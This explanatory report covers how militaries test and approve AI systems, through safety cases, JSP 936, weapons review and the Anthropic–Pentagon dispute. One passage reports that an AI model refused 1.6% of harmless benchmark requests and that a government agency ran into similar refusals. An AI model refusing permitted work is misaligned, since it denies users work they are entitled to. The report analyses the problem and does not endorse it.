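| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

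The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if all 16 tries were correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, its single-try score of 97.8% would fall to about 70% on this stricter measure. It scored 92.4% because it failed a few questions almost every time and answered nearly all the others correctly every time. Testers can find a steady failure with one try and then exclude that kind of task. Across all 18 models, however, steady failures caused only about half of the shortfall. Testers would have to repeat a question several times to find the rest.

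These results support approving models task by task. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all 16 tries in 97.5% of the groups about mathematics and following procedures, but in only 69.9% of the groups about vision. An army might therefore trust a model to sort a list of vehicles long before it trusted the same model to count vehicles in a photograph.

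A model's consistency also depends on its settings. Users can choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and less reasoning is cheaper and faster. At the lowest setting tested, GPT-6 Astra's consistency fell by only 2.5 percentage points, to about 81%, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's fell by at least 18 points, to 74% or less. A staff that upgraded to the better model but kept the fast setting could easily end up with a less reliable tool. An approval should therefore cover the settings as well as the model.

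Taking a vote among several models would help less than it seems, because many models can fail on the same question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. If an application's function is to answer, a refusal is also a failure, even when the reason for it is caution. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of these harmless requests, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts.

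The error rates don't carry over directly to military work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer errors. Tools might also reduce errors. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Each person saw a question only once, so the study can't show how consistent people are. The method carries over more easily, since the brigade's testers could write each patrol report in four ways and run each version four times.

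### Decisions without an agreed answer

Whether to reinforce a border post often has no right answer, unlike how to fill in a form. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made decisions that encouraged escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. Researchers can use such a simulation to find a tendency in the models it includes, but not to determine how much escalation is too much, because a government that has just been attacked might reasonably want a forceful response.

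Testers can check whether a model's advice is consistent even when they can't check whether it is correct. They could describe a hundred invented crises in four ways each, changing only names, the order of the facts and other details that shouldn't affect the decision. If the model gave the same advice for all four versions in only 80 of the crises, those changes would have altered its advice in the other 20. A commander would want to know that before reading any of its advice. A model that always recommended attacking would also pass this test, so passing wouldn't show that the advice was good.

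### The dispute over Claude

An army could specify the intended function of each application itself, but the model's maker may also want to influence it. Under Anthropic's usage policy, customers agree not to use Claude for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Its terms for the Department of Defense always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforces these limits, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and has no technical means to block a use.

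In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted contractual assurance on those two. Amodei made the case in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office oversees the work on reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic also worried that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

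Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but gave it three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

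The department and Anthropic disagreed less about what they planned to do than about who could decide it. In February, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the department would not put such limits in a contract with a supplier. Michael said Anthropic proposed at a December meeting that the department call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander under fire could hardly wait for that call. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

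On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and the court held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. It added that the department may still choose another supplier.

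On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It held, two to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the department's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented.

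Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by early December. If so, the exclusion that the appeals court upheld was still in force.

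### Authority and fitness

The two rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier. They don't establish how often Claude makes mistakes at a given task, which is an engineering question. Whether a task is legal is separate from how reliably a model performs it. Mass surveillance might work extremely well and still be illegal, and asking a model to count tanks in a photograph is generally legal even if the model often miscounts.

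Both sides mixed technical questions with questions of authority. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to support its claim to a say over how the model was used. The government used a claim about engineering to support its authority to exclude the company. Michael's memorandum warned of hidden biases and of a model that might "drift". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those are fair descriptions of a large neural network, but they apply to Claude's competitors too. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so replacing it with a rival's model wouldn't make the department's AI more predictable.

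The claim about drift was weaker, because the California court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change it, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. The tests use prompts that imitate real applications and compare the model's answers with those of people and other models.

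Commanders have a legal duty to verify targets, so one who knowingly relied on an unreliable model could break the law. "All lawful uses" therefore already excludes some uses for which a model is unfit, but only where somebody has measured its reliability at that task. The testing rules in the directive on autonomous weapons also help to exclude unfit uses. The department can change those rules, although Congress requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

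The government has the better claim to decide which military operations to carry out, because it is accountable to voters and a supplier isn't. Anthropic is better placed to know how its model behaves and where it fails, though it has a commercial interest in how people see its products. A sensible contract could require the maker to disclose known failures and the evidence for them, whoever has the final say over use. The department could then test the model for those failures and use its own results to overrule the maker's advice.

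Neither side's wording would help testers much, because neither specifies what the model is supposed to do. Anthropic's policy excludes two uses and leaves thousands open, while "all lawful uses" excludes only what the law already forbids. To specify the model's function, someone in the department has to describe an application as narrow as the patrol-report form, with its inputs, its outputs and an error rate that the people relying on it can accept.

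## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and on what argument?

Even for an application as narrow as the patrol-report form, somebody has to weigh the test results, the limits on use and the safeguards together and decide whether the system can enter service. Engineers set out the reasoning for that decision in an assurance case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for one stated purpose in stated conditions.

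A case starts from a claim, such as "the vehicle classifier wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand on this road". The evidence might be a test on 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, here that the test vehicles resemble the traffic on the road. A careful author also states the doubts, for example that the testers filmed in June and the aircraft will fly in November. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, in which each claim splits into smaller ones until every branch ends in evidence or in a diamond, which marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

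### Six stages for a learned component

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York designed AMLAS, a method for building such a case alongside the component. It has six stages, and developers go back to an earlier one whenever a later one exposes a problem.

The first stage determines which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. If a person or a second sensor can catch the component's errors, the requirement can be less demanding.

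In the second stage, engineers turn this into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the component should detect pedestrians in any pose with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and that each box it draws should be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down, and doubt that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for an open environment. AMLAS requires engineers to justify the translation in writing and check it with experts or in simulation, but this doesn't close the gap.

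The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If images are missing, the developers have to explain why that is acceptable. The labels must also be accurate. In one study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote, so some of its apparent errors had been errors in the labels.

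In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models, choose one and record their reasons. In the fifth stage, verification, a separate team uses data the developers have never seen to test the model "to breaking point". The team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, including rare combinations of bad conditions, and can also use mathematical proof.

In the sixth stage, engineers put the model into the real system and test it there, perhaps while an older system stays in control. They arrange to monitor whether assumptions such as daylight still hold. They predict the model's likely errors and design a response to each. They repeat this stage for every update.

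*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the full AMLAS process. All 34 could be in order and the system could still be dangerous, because AMLAS covers only the component and assumes that the system's safety requirements are right. Those requirements can be wrong, as they were for the thrust reverser that met its specification but stayed locked on a wet runway.

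### Aviation's second V

Civil aviation is developing a similar process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In 2020 the European regulator EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W instead. The first V covers training the model, and the second covers putting the trained model on the aircraft's hardware.

At a German aerospace congress in 2025, three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, presented *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, which applies the first V to two invented military systems. They begin with a network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera picture during refuelling. They specified that the receiver is an F-15 or an F-16, the tanker flies over sea or desert, and the sky is clear or cloudy.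 In most of the data sets, 30% of the pictures show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither, with equal shares for four kinds of light. But they left the minimum accuracy and the limits on the receiver's roll angle as placeholders.

Their second system finds tanks, missile launchers, airfields and other targets in infrared pictures from a drone. Its minimum accuracy is also a placeholder. They require decoys in 10% of the pictures in most data sets, and in 40% of one test set, although nobody can know what share of an enemy's tanks will be fake. The system must work in deserts, but the more detailed requirements list only snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and towns, so a developer could satisfy the data rules without any pictures of sand dunes. This omission does no harm in an invented example, but it is the kind of mistake reviewers are there to catch.

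The safety ranking is harder to accept, because it requires more rigour for a network that helps to steer a fuel boom than for one that helps to choose what to attack. The refuelling network gets development level D, while the target network gets level E, the lowest, because a human operator makes the decisions. This ranking probably comes from borrowing a civil method that mainly covers danger to aircraft and the people in them. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, a single death on the ground would make the hazard catastrophic. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend the full process for the target network, to make it more effective.

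De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the W-shaped process suits military systems, but that the operating conditions remain a problem. Customers may keep missions secret from the developers, who then collect the wrong pictures. Enemies use decoys and jammers, and the network may need updates more often than civil approval allows. The suggested remedies include involving the customer in training and generating artificial pictures.

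### A case for the vehicle classifier

A short assurance case for the classifier on its unarmed aircraft might start from the claim that, on the approved road, the classifier and its operator together report a civilian vehicle as armoured no more than once in 80 flights on average.

Suppose 40 civilian vehicles pass per hour, so that 120 pass during a three-hour flight. If the system falsely flags one in a thousand, it produces an average of 0.12 false flags per flight. If the operator wrongly accepts one in ten of those, there are 0.012 false reports per flight, or about one every 83 flights. These figures are invented, but a real argument would need evidence for each of them.

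| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 | No false alarm on 3,000 different vehicles | One rare type of vehicle may fool it every time |
| The test vehicles resemble the traffic on the road | Two weeks of footage from the road | Traffic changes when the fighting moves |
| The operator wrongly accepts fewer than one false flag in ten | Operators rejected all 29 false flags planted in an exercise | The exercise was calmer than a real shift |
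| The aircraft stays in the approved area and height range | Ordinary verification of the navigation software | An enemy may jam satellite navigation |
| Somebody notices when conditions change | Trials of a runtime monitor that counts unfamiliar pictures | It may miss changes that look ordinary |

Each of the two rates has 95% confidence, so confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. The third row also poses a practical difficulty. Testers who found no false alarms have none to show the operators, so they would have to draw false boxes around the civilian vehicles that came closest to being classified as tanks. Boxes around randomly chosen cars would make the exercise too easy. A full case would need another branch for missed tanks.

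The weakest claim in the argument is that the test vehicles resemble the traffic. Suppose that families start to leave the area with mattresses and furniture tied to the roofs of their vehicles, and the false alarm rate for such traffic is 5%. The classifier then raises six false flags per flight instead of 0.12. Even if the operator checks each flag as carefully as before, despite having far more to check, false reports become 50 times as common. The approval may exclude refugee columns, but the first few families won't look like a column. More tests on the old footage would strengthen the first row of the table, but not the claim that the test vehicles resemble the traffic.

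### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009.

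BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems and the ministry team missed the fire risk, and he judged their work "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

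Critics of safety cases argue that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop when they have enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known of these critics. Sujan et al. (2016) report complaints that safety cases encourage box-ticking, and cite studies that found little evidence that they help regulators.

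Learned components add a new way to reach the desired conclusion, because developers can easily retrain them until a version passes. Suppose a classifier's true false alarm rate is exactly at the limit of one in a thousand. It has a 5% chance of passing the test on 3,000 vehicles by luck. If a developer trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh vehicles, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reviewers could not distinguish a case that mentions only the successful version from an honest one, so they need a record of every version tested.

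Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them. He concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the Nimrod. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety, and he repeated this in Haddon-Cave (2017). British military aviation still uses safety cases, and the MAA's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on their pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

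Independent review is one remedy, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. Independence helps only if the reviewers have the data, the time and the power to refuse, and if the developer doesn't choose them. They also need a common standard. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people in the field, found that objective criteria for accepting a case are difficult to define. Ideally, different auditors would always reach the same result. An army could measure how far it falls short by giving the same case to two teams and comparing their verdicts.

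The other remedy is to pay people to find counter-evidence, as in the fifth stage of AMLAS. For the classifier, a team might spend two weeks trying to find or build civilian vehicles that it flags. Each one would be recorded in the case, and any error the developers couldn't fix would stay there for the approving official to see. This seems the better remedy because it produces facts about the classifier as well as opinions about the document. It is less certain to work here than it would have been for the Nimrod, because any inspector could have found the aircraft's hot pipe, but a bus that the classifier would flag may not be in anyone's pictures.

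### Who accepts what is left

Some risk always remains, and British policy makes named people responsible for it. The policy for AI is the directive JSP 936, published as MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, but has no scale of dependability. The "risk owners" judge whether the evidence is adequate.

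A project's ethical risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact, determines who must approve the project. Critical risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies such as the investment committee. Moderate and minor risks stay within the armed service or other large organisation that runs the project. Each of these organisations also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risk.

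A weakness of the rating is that it uses the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For the classifier, the operator's check cuts false reports by a factor of ten, which could lower the rating and send the decision to a more junior official. The Patriot crews in Iraq were also a safeguard, but they had trained to trust the system. It would be prudent to calculate the rating again without the least certain safeguard, and to use the higher result to determine who approves the project.

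The directive bars the ministry from using AI for an application if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. It also requires staff to withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right officials have reviewed it. But a cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Di Cooke's brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), urges the ministry to publish the minimum assurance it expects at each level of risk. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Cockburn and Farrow found eight problem areas in applying the directive, including the adequacy of evidence. MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that officials were already discussing an update to their responsible-AI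 policy in December 2025.

### What a weapons lawyer needs

An official's acceptance of a risk doesn't make an unlawful weapon lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

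Suppose an army arms the patrol aircraft. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective, so the lawyer has to know what the classifier can tell apart. An average score isn't enough for this, so the engineers should supply separate error rates for buses, ambulances and other civilian vehicles in each approved condition. They should also describe what happens outside those conditions, what the operator sees, and how late somebody can still call off an attack. JSP 936 calls for part of this, an analysis of which functions belong to people and which to AI, partly to support legal reviews.

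Because the review covers "some or all circumstances", bad results are as useful to the lawyer as good ones. If the classifier often flags buses at dusk, the lawyer might approve the weapon for daylight only. But Article 36 sets no error rate, and each state reviews its own weapons with no duty to publish the result. Lawyers may also disagree about whether an unarmed aircraft's classifier counts as a means of warfare, though it becomes much harder to deny that it does once a headquarters connects the classifier's flags to a weapon.

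### When a change reopens approval

The approval applies to the tested component. CSIS proposes a fast route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same conditions, and a full review for material changes, such as a new design, new conditions or a different level of risk. A full review of every update would leave soldiers with an outdated classifier.

How retraining changes behaviour is a better basis for the decision than the developer's reason for retraining, because a routine reason can still lead to a serious change. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 50 of the 1,000 tanks in a test. They may miss the same 50, or the new version may miss 50 that the old one found. If most of those are one type of carrier, the enemy can use that carrier to avoid detection, although the overall score is the same. JSP 936 requires testers to check existing as well as new behaviour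 after retraining, which should reveal such a change if they compare results for individual pictures.

An approval can also lapse even if the software hasn't changed. CSIS therefore argues that contracts should set the triggers for retraining in advance and name who decides. Its examples of triggers include falling performance, incident reports and changes in the surroundings. Sensible rules for the classifier might look like this.

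| Change | What no longer holds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new footage of the same road | Results for the old weights | Repeat the tests on unused pictures and list every new error |
| A new camera | Results for the old pictures | Film and test again before use |
| A different road | The match between test vehicles and traffic | Study the new traffic and test any unfamiliar types |
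| The enemy starts using netting | The rate of missed tanks | Warn operators at once, then test with netting |
| Flags go directly to a weapon | Nearly the whole case, including the operator's check | New case and new legal review |

In the United States, the last change could also bring the senior review that the directive on autonomous weapons requires.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes a tool that produces a new, dated assurance record each time engineers patch a system. These records give approving officials a reliable history of the changes, but somebody still has to judge whether the new evidence is good enough.

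### What a contract can secure

An army can't repeat these tests if the supplier owns everything needed to run them. JSP 936 tells officials to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts, and to make ownership clear. CSIS finds that the ministry's standard conditions don't go that far because they were written with patents, designs and technical documents in mind.

Cooke's brief proposes clauses that give the ministry rights to training data, weights and test data. A neutral third party would hold copies in case the supplier fails or refuses access. Suppliers would disclose which other companies' models they had built on, and the contract would fund monitoring and retraining for as long as the system is in use. The ministry could also hire testers under a separate contract, so that they depend less on the developer's goodwill. The 20 lucky versions are a reason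 to add a clause requiring suppliers to hand over the results for every version tested.

Suppliers can reasonably object to sharing their weights and data, which may be most of what a small company owns. A supplier could withhold part of its assurance case, but the reviewers would then have to take that part on trust. For a classifier that helps find targets, the army should probably pay more for access or choose another supplier.

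Good policy also has to be built into the documents that programme staff must complete. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) took an imaginary targeting programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software. It found plenty of guidance on human oversight, but no mandatory planning document or review gate that puts the guidance into practice.

### Fast or late

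Both countries are trying to field AI faster. In April 2026 the British ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had taken 6.5 years on average. In the United States, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memo requiring a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

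Advocates of fast approval have good reasons. Until the classifier arrives, operators search the footage alone, and a tank they overlook can kill the soldiers that cautious approval is meant to protect. Delay also makes the evidence out of date, because the enemy's vehicles and disguises change. Some of the most useful data exist only at the front. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the Pentagon's slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance, and proposes explicit assurance claims as a way to combine speed with rigour. Developers waste less time if everyone knows at the start which claims need evidence.

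Those who would wait argue that a mistake does more harm when a whole fleet shares it, and that an army in a hurry may discover the mistake only when it kills civilians. Mistakes can also reduce military strength, as they did when Patriot units lost their authority to fire after the losses in Iraq. Contracts signed in a hurry may tie an army for years to a supplier that it can't check or replace.

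The argument for speed is strongest when the approval covers only the unarmed aircraft on one road and lapses after 60 days. Operators can ignore a bad classifier, and their daily work will produce the evidence for a wider approval. The argument is much weaker for an armed version, whose first serious error can't be undone. Claims of urgency should be scrutinized as closely as claims of safety. An official who wants to skip a month of testing should have to estimate how many tanks the classifier would find in that month that operators would otherwise miss, and show the evidence for that estimate.
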